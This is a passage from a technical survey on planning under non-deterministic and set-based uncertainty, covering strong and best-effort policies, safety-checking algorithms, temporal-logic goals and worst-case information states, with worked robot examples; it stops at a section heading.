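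Even where fairness holds, it does not limit how long success takes or what it costs. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that may want to undo its actions. The agent can always undo adding an item to its cart, at a cost of 1. To undo an order that has shipped, it has to return the item for 10, search again for 1 and put the item back in the cart for 1, so the cheapest recovery costs 12. But the product may become unavailable before it reaches the cart, and then the agent has to search again. Fairness guarantees that the agent eventually succeeds, but no finite budget is sure to cover the attempts. Canonaco and colleagues prove that when every action has a positive cost, the worst-case cost of a guaranteed recovery is finite exactly when the recovery policy contains no cycle. They suggest that an agent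 may need human approval before it takes an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable bound.

### Working backwards from the goal

To find the states from which a strong policy exists, a planner can start at the goal and work backwards. With $G$ for the set of goal states, it computes

$$R_0 = G, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \{\, s : \emptyset \neq T(s,a) \subseteq R_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

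Each round adds the states in which some action leads into the current set whatever happens. The planner stops when a round adds nothing.

For the delivery robot, $R_0$ contains only the office. The first round adds the stairs, because climbing leads only to the office. It does not add the lobby, because the guard might send the robot to the stairs, which are not yet in the set. The second round adds the lobby, because both of the guard's answers now lead into the set. The third round adds nothing, because the ramp might lead to the ditch, waiting leads back to the dock, and the lift might not move. The robot therefore has a strong policy only from the office, the stairs and the lobby.

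The planner finds every state from which the agent can guarantee reaching the goal. In any state outside the final set, every action has at least one outcome that is also outside, or else the planner would have added the state. If such an outcome occurs every time, the agent never reaches the goal.

The rounds also supply the policy. In each state, the agent takes an action whose outcomes all belong to earlier rounds. If the outcomes only had to lie in the final set, the agent could loop forever. Going back from the stairs to the lobby keeps the robot inside the set, but the guard could send it to the stairs again every time. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2013) expresses the requirement in terms of distance. Every outcome of the action must bring the agent at least one round closer to the goal.

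If actions have costs $c(s,a)$, a similar backward calculation gives the worst-case value of each state:

$$J(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, c(s,a) + \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} J(s') \Bigr], \qquad J(s) = 0 \text{ at the goal.}$$

When every action costs 1, $J(s)$ is the number of the round in which the planner added $s$. The robot needs at most one step from the stairs and at most two from the lobby.

Small changes to the construction give the other kinds of policy. For weak policies, each round adds every state in which some action has at least one outcome in the current set. The first round now adds the lobby and the lift along with the stairs, and the second adds the dock. For strong cyclic policies, the planner can start with all states and remove any from which the agent can't reach the goal using only actions whose outcomes all remain in the set. The ditch goes first, since it has no way out. That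 rules out the ramp, so the robot can only wait at the dock. The dock is then removed too, while the lift stays.

Real problems usually have too many states to list one by one. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso) presented MBP, an early planner based on model checking, a family of techniques for verifying hardware and software. Symbolic model checking represents a large set of states by a logical formula, so a planner can process the whole set at once.

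### Avoiding failure instead of reaching a goal

Some tasks have no end, such as staying out of the ditch. The modeller marks certain states as failures, and the agent needs a policy that never enters them. Give a state the value 1 if nature can force a failure from there and 0 if the agent can prevent it. Every failure state has the value 1, and for every other state

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s').$$

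The states with value 0 make up the *safe region*.

The equation alone does not determine every value. The robot can stay at the dock by waiting, so the equation only requires $V(\text{Dock})$ to equal itself, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. The planner finds the right values by starting with 0 everywhere except at the failure states and raising a value only when the equation requires it. The dock then keeps the value 0, which is correct because a robot that waits there forever never enters the ditch.

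In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) turn this into an algorithm called Prop-U, for "propagate unsafe". It keeps a list of unsafe states, which at first holds only the failure states. It takes a state off the list and labels every action that might lead there as dangerous. If all the actions in some state are now dangerous, that state is unsafe too and goes on the list. Once the list is empty, every state that was never on it is safe.

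If the ditch is the only failure, Prop-U labels the ramp dangerous. Waiting is not dangerous, so the dock is safe and the algorithm stops. If trucks need the dock and the robot is not allowed to wait there, the ramp is its only action, so the dock becomes unsafe. If the model also included the streets outside, the algorithm would then label as unsafe any street where every action might lead to the dock.

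Fairness does not help the agent avoid failure, because a failure happens after finitely many steps and fairness only restricts infinite runs. Schmalz and Jain still use fairness to show that a planner for strong cyclic policies can also solve avoidance problems. They add an artificial goal and make it a possible outcome of every action outside the failure states, while actions in a failure state lead only back to that state. A policy that avoids failure can then reach the artificial goal at every step, and under fairness it eventually does, whereas a policy that might fail can get stuck in a failure state. The new problem therefore has a strong cyclic policy exactly when the original has a safe one.

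### Three algorithms for finding out whether a state is safe

Prop-U handles each possible transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of transitions. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case, but they could not use Prop-U on their own test problems. They wanted to check whether a single state was safe, typically one that a learned policy had reached during testing. Their problems had up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70, which allows more than $10^{147}$ combinations. The failure condition was short but covered exponentially many states, and Prop-U ran out of memory while listing them, before it had propagated anything. They also tried binary decision diagrams, which can store huge sets of states compactly. The diagrams could hold the failure states but grew too large after a few steps of propagation.

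In 2025, Jain and other colleagues had already developed TarjanSafe, an algorithm that works forwards from the state in question. It picks an action, follows every outcome, and does the same at each state it reaches, trying a different action whenever it runs into an unsafe state. If every branch leads back to states already in the plan, the agent can stay among those states forever, so TarjanSafe can prove that a state is safe after looking at a tiny part of the model. However, it labels the states in a loop safe only once it has explored the whole loop, which can be very slow. Schmalz and Jain built a family of problems in which the states form layers, each layer doubles the number of paths, and the last layer leads back to the start. All the states belong to one big loop, so TarjanSafe explores the same states again for each path that leads to them. With $d$ layers there are $2d+2$ states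 and $2^d$ paths, so 30 layers give 62 states and over a billion paths. None of these problems contains a failure state, so Prop-U would finish at once.

Schmalz and Jain's own proposal is iPI ("improved policy iteration"). It starts with a candidate policy and follows all the policy's outcomes from the starting state. If an action might lead to a state already marked unsafe, iPI tries another action, and if none is left, it marks the current state unsafe too. It makes further passes until one meets no unsafe state, which proves the policy safe, or until it marks the starting state unsafe. One pass may not be enough, because iPI can accept a state before it discovers that one of the possible next states is unsafe. But each inconclusive pass marks at least one new state, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states.

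The table gives the running times up to constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number of actions counted over all states, and $b$ is the largest number of outcomes of any action.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | at least $2^m$ |
| Prop-U | number of failure states | $bm$ |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | at most $bmn$ |

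Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on policies they had trained as small neural networks. Most of the benchmarks came from the earlier work on TarjanSafe and included stacking blocks, transporting packages, and control tasks such as balancing an inverted pendulum. The two algorithms showed no significant difference on these, and iPI decided almost every case within a second. Safe policies in these problems often contain short cycles, which both algorithms find quickly, and neither has to look far ahead to prove that a state is unsafe.

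Another benchmark is based on the game Flappy Bird. The bird moves up or down, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right edge it starts again at the left, so a safe policy must avoid the obstacles forever. The problem therefore forms one big loop, as in the layered problems. For safe states, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe. For unsafe states, the two performed about equally well, since an algorithm can prove a state unsafe without exploring every path. The advantage of iPI therefore depends on the shape of the problem, but iPI was never much slower than TarjanSafe.

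### What to do when no strong policy exists

At the dock, the robot has no strong policy, and a planner that looks only for strong policies would report this and stop. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, describe a robot in the same position. It has to build an arch out of blocks, and a human may move blocks after each of its moves. The human can always take the arch apart, so no policy guarantees success. But the human might help or stay out of the way, and the robot should be ready to use that opportunity.

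*Best-effort* policies result from applying the dominance rule to whole policies. The definition treats nature as following a fixed plan that determines its response to everything that could happen. A policy is best-effort if no other policy reaches the goal against every plan that it succeeds against and at least one more. When a strong policy exists, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong ones.

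A best-effort policy always exists. This needs proof because an agent that can remember the past has infinitely many policies, and there might be a better one for each of them. De Giacomo and colleagues prove it by assigning a value to each history, meaning everything that has happened up to some point. For a given policy, a history is winning if the policy will reach the goal whatever nature does next, losing if it will fail whatever nature does, and pending otherwise. Winning is better than pending, and pending is better than losing. They show that a policy is best-effort exactly when it gets the best possible value at every history it can encounter. To construct one, the planner can start with any policy. At a history where the policy does worse than it could, the planner replaces its behaviour from then on with that of a policy that gets the best value. Repeating this for the remaining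 histories leads, in the limit, to a best-effort policy.

When the goal is just to reach certain states, there is a simple recipe. Let $R$ be the set of states with a strong policy and $W$ the set of states with a weak one. Then

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the strong policy's action} & \text{if } s \in R,\\ \text{the weak policy's action} & \text{if } s \in W \text{ but } s \notin R,\\ \text{any action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

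This requires one strong policy that works from every state in $R$ and one weak policy that works from every state in $W$, and the backward constructions produce both. The delivery robot drives up the ramp, asks the guard, climbs the stairs if it has to, and presses the button if it is in the lift. It does not enter the lift from the lobby, because the lift might never move and the guard's route always works.

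The same example shows that a best-effort policy can be reckless. A robot that waits at the dock forever never delivers the parcel, whereas one that tries the ramp sometimes does, so trying the ramp dominates waiting. Under the definition, ending up in the ditch is no worse than waiting at the dock, and the likelihood of success doesn't matter. If there were a second ramp, dry and with a handrail, but with the same two possible outcomes, neither ramp would dominate the other because each could work when the other failed. Both choices would therefore be best-effort.

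### FONDANT

*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, September 2026) presents a planner that finds both strong and best-effort policies. The planner describes a state by the set of facts that are true in it. In its planning language, goals and actions can require facts to be true but cannot require them to be false, so extra true facts never block an action or a goal. If the robot can reach the office when it is on the stairs with the parcel, it can still do so when the lights are also on. FONDANT therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts that are enough for success. Each set has an action and a rank, and the agent takes the action with the lowest rank among the sets whose facts are all true in the current state. The planner builds these sets backwards from the goal, much as in the construction above.

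Aminof and colleagues tested strong planning on 222 problem instances from eight domains, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. A strong policy exists for 213 of them. The planner FONDANT solved all 213, each within 12.2 seconds, while two leading planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT, solved 204 and 162. FONDANT also proved that the other nine instances have no strong policy, taking at most four seconds for each, which neither of the other planners managed. On the 204 instances that both FONDANT and PR2 solved, FONDANT averaged 0.5 seconds and PR2 averaged 24.1. Two domains caused PR2's high average, and PR2 was faster in the other six. FONDANT spends a fixed amount of time on preparation, which reduces the total time only when the problem is hard.

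The researchers had to edit two of the domains first, one in which changing a tyre could fail and another in which an action could have no effect. With those outcomes in the model, only 3 of the 15 tyre problems have a strong policy, and none of the 15 problems in the other domain does. As with the lift, an action that may do nothing may do nothing every time. Strong planning is therefore often too strict for a world in which actions sometimes don't work, unless the modeller assumes fairness or limits the number of failures.

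The tests of best-effort planning used 47 instances from the makers of BeSyftP, an earlier tool. FONDANT produced answers for 46 of them and BeSyftP for 34. On those 34, FONDANT averaged 0.3 seconds and BeSyftP 75 seconds. Of the 46, 36 have a strong policy and 2 have no chance of success, so best-effort planning does more than a strong planner would on only 8.

### Goals and assumptions in temporal logic

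A set of goal states cannot express everything a user might want, such as cleaning the lab before the office. Researchers often write such goals in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators like "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Two example formulas are "eventually the lab is clean, and after that, eventually the office is clean" and "always not in the ditch". A variant called LTLf applies to finite runs.

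The planner first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the goal the agent has achieved. For the cleaning goal, the automaton only has to record whether the robot has cleaned nothing relevant yet, the lab, or the lab and then the office. The planner then pairs each state of the environment with each stage of the automaton and runs the same backward construction on the pairs. For some formulas, the automaton is enormous.

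Temporal logic can also describe what nature may do. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) writes both the agent's task and an assumption about the environment as formulas, and looks for a strategy (its word for a policy) that succeeds in every environment that satisfies the assumption. The modeller might assume that the lift never ignores the button three times in a row. Pressing the button is then a strong policy that needs at most three presses, whereas fairness sets no limit. Some environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. Otherwise there would be no environments to test a strategy against, and every strategy would count as a success.

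With temporal goals, the two versions of fairness are no longer equivalent. Aminof and colleagues (2019) give an example with three positions in a row. From the left or the right, the agent's only action takes it to the middle, and from the middle, the same action may take it to either side. The goal is to be on the left at some point and on the left again two steps later. If each direction has a positive probability, the agent meets this goal with probability 1. But if the sequence left, middle, right, middle repeats forever, the agent never meets the goal. This sequence is still fair under the rule that every outcome must keep occurring, because the agent goes both ways from the middle infinitely often.

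Aminof and colleagues found three published planning methods that don't account for this difference. The methods pair the environment with an automaton and assume fairness for the pairs. Pairing splits the middle position into several states, depending on what has happened before, and assuming fairness for each state is stronger than assuming it for the middle position. The methods are correct if outcomes are random, but they can wrongly classify a plan as successful if the modeller has assumed only that each outcome keeps occurring.

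A user may also have several goals and care more about some than others. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, consider lists of goals in which each goal includes the one before it and is harder to achieve. In their example, a robot should clean Office D, preferably clean Lab II as well, and ideally clean the lab first. The robot can always get to the office if it goes there first, but the way to the lab leads through security gates that the building manager may close at any time. If the robot goes to the lab first, it might get stuck there and never clean the office.

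De Giacomo and colleagues look for an *adaptive* strategy, which at every moment guarantees the hardest goal it can. Without giving up that guarantee, it also leaves open the hardest further goal that it can reach if outcomes are favorable. The robot therefore goes to Office D by the open route, cleans it, and continues to Lab II if the gates are still open. Planning for one goal at a time does not ensure this, because a best-effort strategy for the office alone could stop once the office is clean, and one for both rooms could go to the lab first and get stuck. They prove that an adaptive strategy always exists and that their algorithm for finding one is correct, but they do not report experiments. The algorithm compares the goals in pairs, so the work grows with the square of the number of goals.

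A list of goals can also make the delivery robot less reckless. Suppose its first goal is never to enter the ditch, and its second is to reach the office and never enter the ditch. At the dock, it can guarantee the first goal by staying where it is. Taking the ramp, the only way from there to the office, would give up that guarantee, so an adaptive strategy keeps the robot at the dock. If it starts in the lobby, it can guarantee both goals, so it delivers the parcel.

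## How does an agent plan when it knows only which states are possible?

The delivery robot could always see where it was, but a robot that can't has to plan with its possible-state set, which contains all the states consistent with what it has seen and done.

### Uncertain variables

Nair (2011), in *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation*, adapts the notation of probability theory to this kind of reasoning. A random variable is a function that gives a value for each scenario $\omega$ in a set $\Omega$. A scenario settles everything the agent doesn't know, such as the starting state and every later disturbance. An *uncertain variable* is the same kind of function, but without any probabilities on $\Omega$. For uncertain variables $X$ and $Y$, the agent can only ask which values are possible:

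$$\operatorname{range}(X) = \{X(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega\},$$
$$\operatorname{range}(X, Y) = \{(X(\omega), Y(\omega)) : \omega \in \Omega\},$$
$$\operatorname{range}(X \mid y) = \{X(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega,\ Y(\omega) = y\}.$$

These are the *marginal range* of $X$, the *joint range* of $X$ and $Y$, and the *conditional range* of $X$ given that $Y$ has the value $y$.

A robot starts in cell 1 or 2 of a five-cell corridor with a wall at the far end of cell 5. Each move takes it one or two cells towards the wall, and it stops at cell 5. The marginal range of its starting cell is {1, 2}, and that of its cell after one move is {2, 3, 4}. The joint range contains the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 4), but not (1, 4), because no move is three cells long. If someone sees the robot in cell 4 after the move, the conditional range of the starting cell is {2}.

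Nair calls two uncertain variables *unrelated* if every combination of their values is possible. Unrelatedness is the counterpart of independence in probability theory. The robot's starting cell and the length of its first move are unrelated, but its starting cell and next cell are not.

A range, like a set of outcomes, does not imply that its values are equally likely. In Nair's example, a signal and noise each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If the two are independent and uniformly distributed, their sum is more likely to be near 0 than near −1 or 1. If they are unrelated uncertain variables, the agent can conclude only that the sum lies between −1 and 1.

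### Updating the possible-state set

In these terms, the possible-state set is the conditional range of the current state given the agent's history. The agent does not have to recompute it from the whole history at every step. If $P_t$ is the current set, $u$ the action and $y$ the next observation, it can first take every possible successor,

$$P^-_{t+1} = \{\, f(x,u,w) : x \in P_t,\ w \in W \,\},$$

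and then delete the states that could not have produced $y$:

$$P_{t+1} = \{\, x \in P^-_{t+1} : h(x,n) = y \text{ for some } n \in N \,\}.$$

Here $h$ describes the sensor and $N$ is the set of possible measurement errors.

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a sensor that correctly reports whether it is at the wall, in cell 5. It starts with the set {1, 2}. After one move, the set is {2, 3, 4}, and the reading "no wall" deletes nothing. A second move gives {3, 4, 5}. Another "no wall" deletes cell 5 and leaves {3, 4}. (A Bayesian agent would also track how likely each cell is.)

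The second reading also narrows down where the robot was after the first move. It must have been in cell 2 or 3, because from cell 4 the second move would have taken it to the wall, which the reading rules out. The update does not record this, and the agent doesn't need it to plan, because what happens next depends only on where the robot is now.

The update is exact when the disturbances are unrelated to each other and to the starting state, as Dave and colleagues assume throughout their work. Suppose instead that the robot starts in cell 1 and its moves are either all one cell long or all two, depending on its wheels. After two moves it is in cell 3 or cell 5, but the update also includes cell 4 because it allows for one short move and one long one. The modeller can fix this by making the type of wheel part of the state.

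An agent with several sensors can find the set of states that each reading allows and take the intersection. Nair proves that this gives exactly the right set if the readings are unrelated once the state is given. Otherwise the intersection may include impossible states, though it never leaves out a possible one. For example, suppose that temperature shifts the readings of two position sensors in opposite directions by the same amount, at most one cell. If both read 3, each reading allows {2, 3, 4}, and so does the intersection. But the errors cancel in the average, so the robot must be in cell 3.

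### Storing sets of continuous states

A position in metres has infinitely many possible values, so the agent can't list them. *Set-membership estimation* tracks the states consistent with bounded disturbances and measurement errors, often by storing a simple shape that contains them all.

Storing a box takes only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The intersection of two overlapping boxes is also a box, but a rotated box generally is not. Suppose the state turns by 45 degrees at each step and the agent initially knows only that it lies in a square with horizontal and vertical sides. After one step the true set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the agent stores that box and repeats the process, the stored box doubles in area at every step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the stored box has $2^8 = 256$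 times its area, even with no disturbance.

An ellipsoid avoids this problem, because any linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. However, adding a set of disturbances or cutting away what a measurement excludes usually produces some other shape, and the agent has to enclose that shape in a new ellipsoid. A *zonotope* is a set of the form

$$\{\, c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_k g_k : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\},$$

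with a centre $c$ and vectors $g_1, \dots, g_k$. Linear maps and disturbances that themselves form a zonotope cause no error here. But each disturbance adds more vectors to the list, so the agent must sometimes replace the zonotope by a simpler and larger one, and measurements can still cut it into shapes that no zonotope matches. All three shapes are also convex. If the robot is in one of two rooms at opposite ends of a building, any convex set that covers both possibilities also contains everything in between.

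If the stored set contains every possible state, a policy that works for every state in the set also works in reality. But if the set also includes states that aren't actually possible, the agent can be too cautious or may find no policy that works for the whole set. Leaving out possible states is worse, because the policy may then fail in reality.

### Planning with the full history

The agent could choose its actions using its entire *memory* $m_t$, which is all observations up to time $t$ and all earlier actions. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) starts with problems in which the only cost, $c(x,u)$, comes at the final time $T$ and depends on the state $x$ and action $u$ at that time.

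They treat the memory as the state of a new problem. The agent always knows its own memory, and the next memory is the current one plus the latest action and the next observation. The new problem is therefore fully observable, and the agent can work backwards from the end. The worst-case value of a final memory is

$$V_T(m_T) = \min_u \; \max_{x \in \operatorname{range}(X_T \mid m_T)} c(x,u),$$

and the value of an earlier memory is

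$$V_t(m_t) = \min_u \; \max_{y \in \operatorname{range}(Y_{t+1} \mid m_t, u)} V_{t+1}(m_t, u, y).$$

For each action, the agent finds the observation that would leave it in the worst position, then takes the action whose worst position is least bad. The ranges do not depend on the agent's policy, because the memory already records the agent's past actions.

Some agents need to limit the highest cost at any single moment, such as the peak water level in a reservoir. In their 2023 paper, Dave and colleagues cover this case by comparing the present with the future at each step:

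$$V_t(m_t) = \min_u \max\Bigl\{ \max_{c \in \operatorname{range}(C_t \mid m_t,u)} c,\;\; \max_{y \in \operatorname{range}(Y_{t+1} \mid m_t,u)} V_{t+1}(m_t,u,y) \Bigr\}.$$

Both programs involve too many memories. With two actions and two possible readings, there can be $2^{21}$ memories by time 10, or about two million. But the corridor has five cells, so there are only 31 nonempty possible-state sets.

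### Replacing the history with the set

An *information state* is a summary of the agent's memory that lets it plan as well as it could with the full memory. For problems with a cost at the end, Dave and colleagues require the summary to give the same worst-case final cost as the full memory and, for each action, the same set of possible next summaries.

The possible-state set meets both requirements. The worst final cost is a maximum over the states in the set, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the memory. The current set and the action determine which observations are possible, and together with the observation the agent then receives, they determine the next set.

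We can then work backwards to show that the agent needs nothing else. At time $T$, two memories with the same possible-state set have the same value. Suppose this is also true at time $t+1$. Two memories with the same set at time $t$ lead to the same possible next sets under each action, and hence to the same worst value, so they have the same value at time $t$ too. The agent can therefore solve a smaller program,

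$$V_t(P) = \min_u \; \max_{y} V_{t+1}(P'_{u,y}),$$

where $P'_{u,y}$ is the updated set and $y$ ranges over the observations possible from $P$ under $u$. The same argument works when the agent wants to limit the highest cost at any moment, provided that each cost depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the robot in the corridor knows it is in {3, 4}. It can move once more or stay where it is, and then it must recharge. Plugging in directly costs 0 in cell 5 and 10 elsewhere. Using an extension cable costs 1 in cell 4 and 10 elsewhere. If the robot stays, it might be in cell 3, where both ways of recharging cost 10. If it moves, the set becomes {4, 5} and the sensor tells it which cell it is in, so the cost is 1 or 0. The worst-case cost is 10 for staying and 1 for moving, so the robot should move. A robot that began in cell 2 and has moved once also has the set {3, 4}, so it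 should make the same decision despite its different history.

If the sensor sometimes gives no reading, the robot might have to recharge knowing only that it is in {4, 5}, where either choice could cost 10. Its worst-case value then rises from 1 to 10, however rarely the sensor fails. Nair's measure of information also doesn't depend on how often the sensor fails. It is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of groups into which the possible states can be divided so that every possible reading identifies the right group. For the cells {4, 5}, the reliable sensor provides one bit and the unreliable one provides zero.

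### When costs add up

The set of possible states is not always enough if the agent cares about its total cost. Suppose a robot is in cell 3 or 4 and can't see how much energy it has used. If its wheels slipped, it is in cell 3 and has used 12 units. Otherwise, it is in cell 4 and has used 2. It can now take one of two routes. Route A uses another 1 unit from cell 3 or 6 from cell 4, while route B uses another 5 from cell 3 or 1 from cell 4.

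| Current cell | Energy used so far | Total with route A | Total with route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The robot should choose A, because its worst total energy use is 13 units, compared with 17 for B. If it compared only the energy still needed, it would choose B, which takes at most 5 more units, whereas A could take 6. If the energy already used were 2 for cell 3 and 12 for cell 4, the worst totals would be 18 for A and 13 for B, so B would be better. The possible-state set is {3, 4} in both cases, so the robot can't determine the better route from that set alone.

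The agent can solve this by keeping a number for each possible state, called the *maximum cost-to-come*. This is the highest cost it could have incurred so far if it is now in that state. Call it $G_t(x)$, and set it to $-\infty$ for impossible states. If the next state $x'$ is consistent with the new observation, the update is

$$G_{t+1}(x') = \max\{\, G_t(x) + c(x,u) : f(x,u,w) = x' \text{ for some } w \in W \,\},$$

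and otherwise $G_{t+1}(x') = -\infty$. The highest past cost is enough because two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so the cheaper history can never produce the worst total.

Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs*, use a version that subtracts the highest entry from every entry. For the robot, this gives 0 for cell 3 and −10 for cell 4. The subtraction changes every total by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice of action.

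A more direct method adds the past cost to the state and keeps the set of possible state-cost pairs. With five cells and ten possible past costs, there are $2^{50}$ such sets, about a million billion. The maximum cost-to-come assigns each cell one of ten costs or $-\infty$, so there are at most $11^5 = 161{,}051$ combinations. But when the state is continuous, the agent must store a whole function. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) traces this kind of information state to the control theorists James and Baras and notes that it can be updated recursively but is generally not finite-dimensional.

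The set of possible states can be enough for planning even with total costs, provided that every possible state has the same past cost. This happens when costs before the end depend only on the agent's actions, or when the agent sees each cost as it arises, for example on an energy meter. The meter reading may also help the agent rule out states.

In *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon*, Dave, Faros and colleagues (2023) extend these results to tasks without a fixed end. They multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If past costs are hidden, the agent also has to keep track of $\gamma^t$, because differences in past cost keep their size while new costs count for less and less. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a difference of 10 in past cost matters as much after 100 steps as a difference of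 about 210 in the cost of the current step. If the agent can see its costs, it needs neither $\gamma^t$ nor the maximum cost-to-come.

### Approximate information states

Even the possible-state set can be too complicated to plan with, and an agent that doesn't know how its environment works can't compute it. In both cases the agent can use a rougher summary, which Dave and colleagues call an *approximate information state*. It has to meet the two requirements for an information state only approximately:

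- The worst current cost given the summary differs from the worst current cost given the full memory by at most $\varepsilon_t$.
- The set of possible next summaries given the current summary is within a distance $\delta_t$ of the set given the full memory.

The distance between sets is the *Hausdorff distance*, which is at most $\delta$ if every point in each set is within $\delta$ of some point in the other. For example, {1, 2} and {1, 5} are 3 apart, because the point in {1, 2} closest to 5 is 2. Similar summaries must also lead to similar sets of next summaries.

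The agent plans as if the summary were exact. For problems in which the highest single cost matters, Dave and colleagues prove that its worst-case cost exceeds the optimum by at most $2\alpha_0$, where

$$\alpha_t = \max\{\varepsilon_t,\; \alpha_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\delta_t\}, \qquad \alpha_{T+1} = 0.$$

The number $L_{t+1}$ limits how quickly the computed value can change from one summary to another. The factor of 2 appears because the computed value can differ by $\alpha_0$ from the optimum and by another $\alpha_0$ from the value the policy achieves.

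Suppose the task runs from time 0 to time 10, with $\varepsilon_t = 0.5$, $\delta_t = 0.1$ and $L_t = 1$ up to the final time. The prediction errors accumulate, so $\alpha_0 = 0.5 + 10 \times 0.1 = 1.5$ and the loss is at most 3. Halving the cost error reduces the limit to 2.5, while halving the prediction error reduces it to 2. Dave and colleagues therefore recommend improving the predictions first. When costs are summed over time, errors about the cost accumulate too. In the discounted problem, the limit is $2\hat{L}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\hat{L}$ again depends on how quickly the value can change. With $\gamma = 0.97$, this is about 67 times $\hat{L}\varepsilon$, so a small error in the summary can allow a large loss.

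An agent can summarize the possible states by rounding each one to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Unlike an enclosing box, the rounded set may leave out the true state. Dave and colleagues tested rounding on a 9×9 grid with obstacles, where an agent chases a target for six steps and its penalty is the distance left between them. The target can move one cell per step, and the agent's reading of the target's position can be off by one cell. The table compares the exact program with the rounded one for five starting positions.

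| Exact worst-case distance | Exact program, seconds | Distance computed with rounding | Rounded program, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.6 | 6 | 27.1 |
| 9 | 1,215.2 | 10 | 196.6 |
| 6 | 1,906.7 | 6 | 272.3 |
| 6 | 270.9 | 5 | 66.5 |
| 9 | 2,110.9 | 9 | 329.8 |

Rounding made the calculation about three to seven times faster. But in the fourth case the rounded program computed a worst-case distance of 5, although no policy can guarantee less than 6. A designer who needs a guarantee therefore has to add the error bound to the computed value.

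In another test, from the 2023 paper by Dave and colleagues, an agent repairs a wall while an attacker damages it. The agent sees the attacker's position only imperfectly and tries to limit the greatest total damage at any time. Over six starting positions, rounding cut the computing time by 31% to 50%. In 5,000 simulations per starting position, rounding left the greatest damage unchanged for four positions and raised it from 2 to 3 for the other two. The disturbances were random, so the true worst cases may be higher.

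### Learning the summary from data

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can learn to summarize its history from recorded observations, actions and costs. In the method Dave and colleagues propose, the agent first explores, then collects all the observations that followed each history and action in the data and notes the highest cost. A neural network learns to compress the history into a short list of numbers, from which other networks predict the set of next observations and the highest cost. Training reduces the errors in these predictions, using a smooth substitute for the Hausdorff distance. The agent then plans with this list as its state.

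Another test used a similar chase in which the agent did not know how the target moved or how the sensor worked. The agent learned a summary of 24 numbers from 30 million training runs. The test compared it with an agent that used only its latest observation, measuring the largest final distance from the target in 1,000 simulations per starting position. With eight steps, the largest distance was one or two cells shorter for the agent with the learned summary from five of six starting positions, and the same from the other. With four steps, that agent did better from three positions and equally well from the rest. This fits the idea that memory matters more in longer tasks, though six starting positions on one grid are not much evidence.

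The learned sets contain only outcomes that occurred during exploration or that the network filled in. If a rare outcome is missing, the policy may not account for it. The bound on the loss also holds only if the summary is accurate for the true ranges. Collecting the data becomes harder as tasks get longer, because the agent needs many examples of each history to see everything that can follow it.

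For the discounted problem, Dave and colleagues combined a learned summary with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run cost of each action. Their agent chased a target on a 5×5 grid and could stop at any time. Each step added 2 to its cost, and stopping added ten times its distance from the target. They trained the agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes and compared it with an ordinary Q-learning agent that used only the latest observation. In 10,000 simulations per starting position, the new agent had a lower worst-case cost from most positions. Because the two agents differed in both their memory and how they treated risk, the comparison does not show how much the learned summary contributed.

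## What is gained and lost compared with a stochastic POMDP?

The robot in the five-cell corridor ended up knowing only that it was in cell 3 or cell 4. Suppose it also knows some odds. It is equally likely to start in cell 1 or cell 2, and each move is equally likely to be one cell long or two. It can then keep a belief distribution $b_t$ and update it with Bayes' rule after each action $u$ and observation $y$:

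$$b_{t+1}(x') \;\propto\; P(y \mid x') \sum_x P(x' \mid x, u)\, b_t(x).$$

The sum is the predicted probability that the robot will be in a given cell. Multiplying it by the factor in front gives more weight to cells where the reading is likely, and the robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move and "no wall" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
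| After the second move, before the reading | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| After the second "no wall" | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

There are eight equally likely combinations of a starting cell and two moves. One ends in cell 3, three end in cell 4, and the reading rules out the other four. The robot is therefore three times as likely to be in cell 4 as in cell 3. The possible-state set {3, 4} contains the cells with nonzero probability but omits how likely each one is.

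### Evidence that a set cannot weigh

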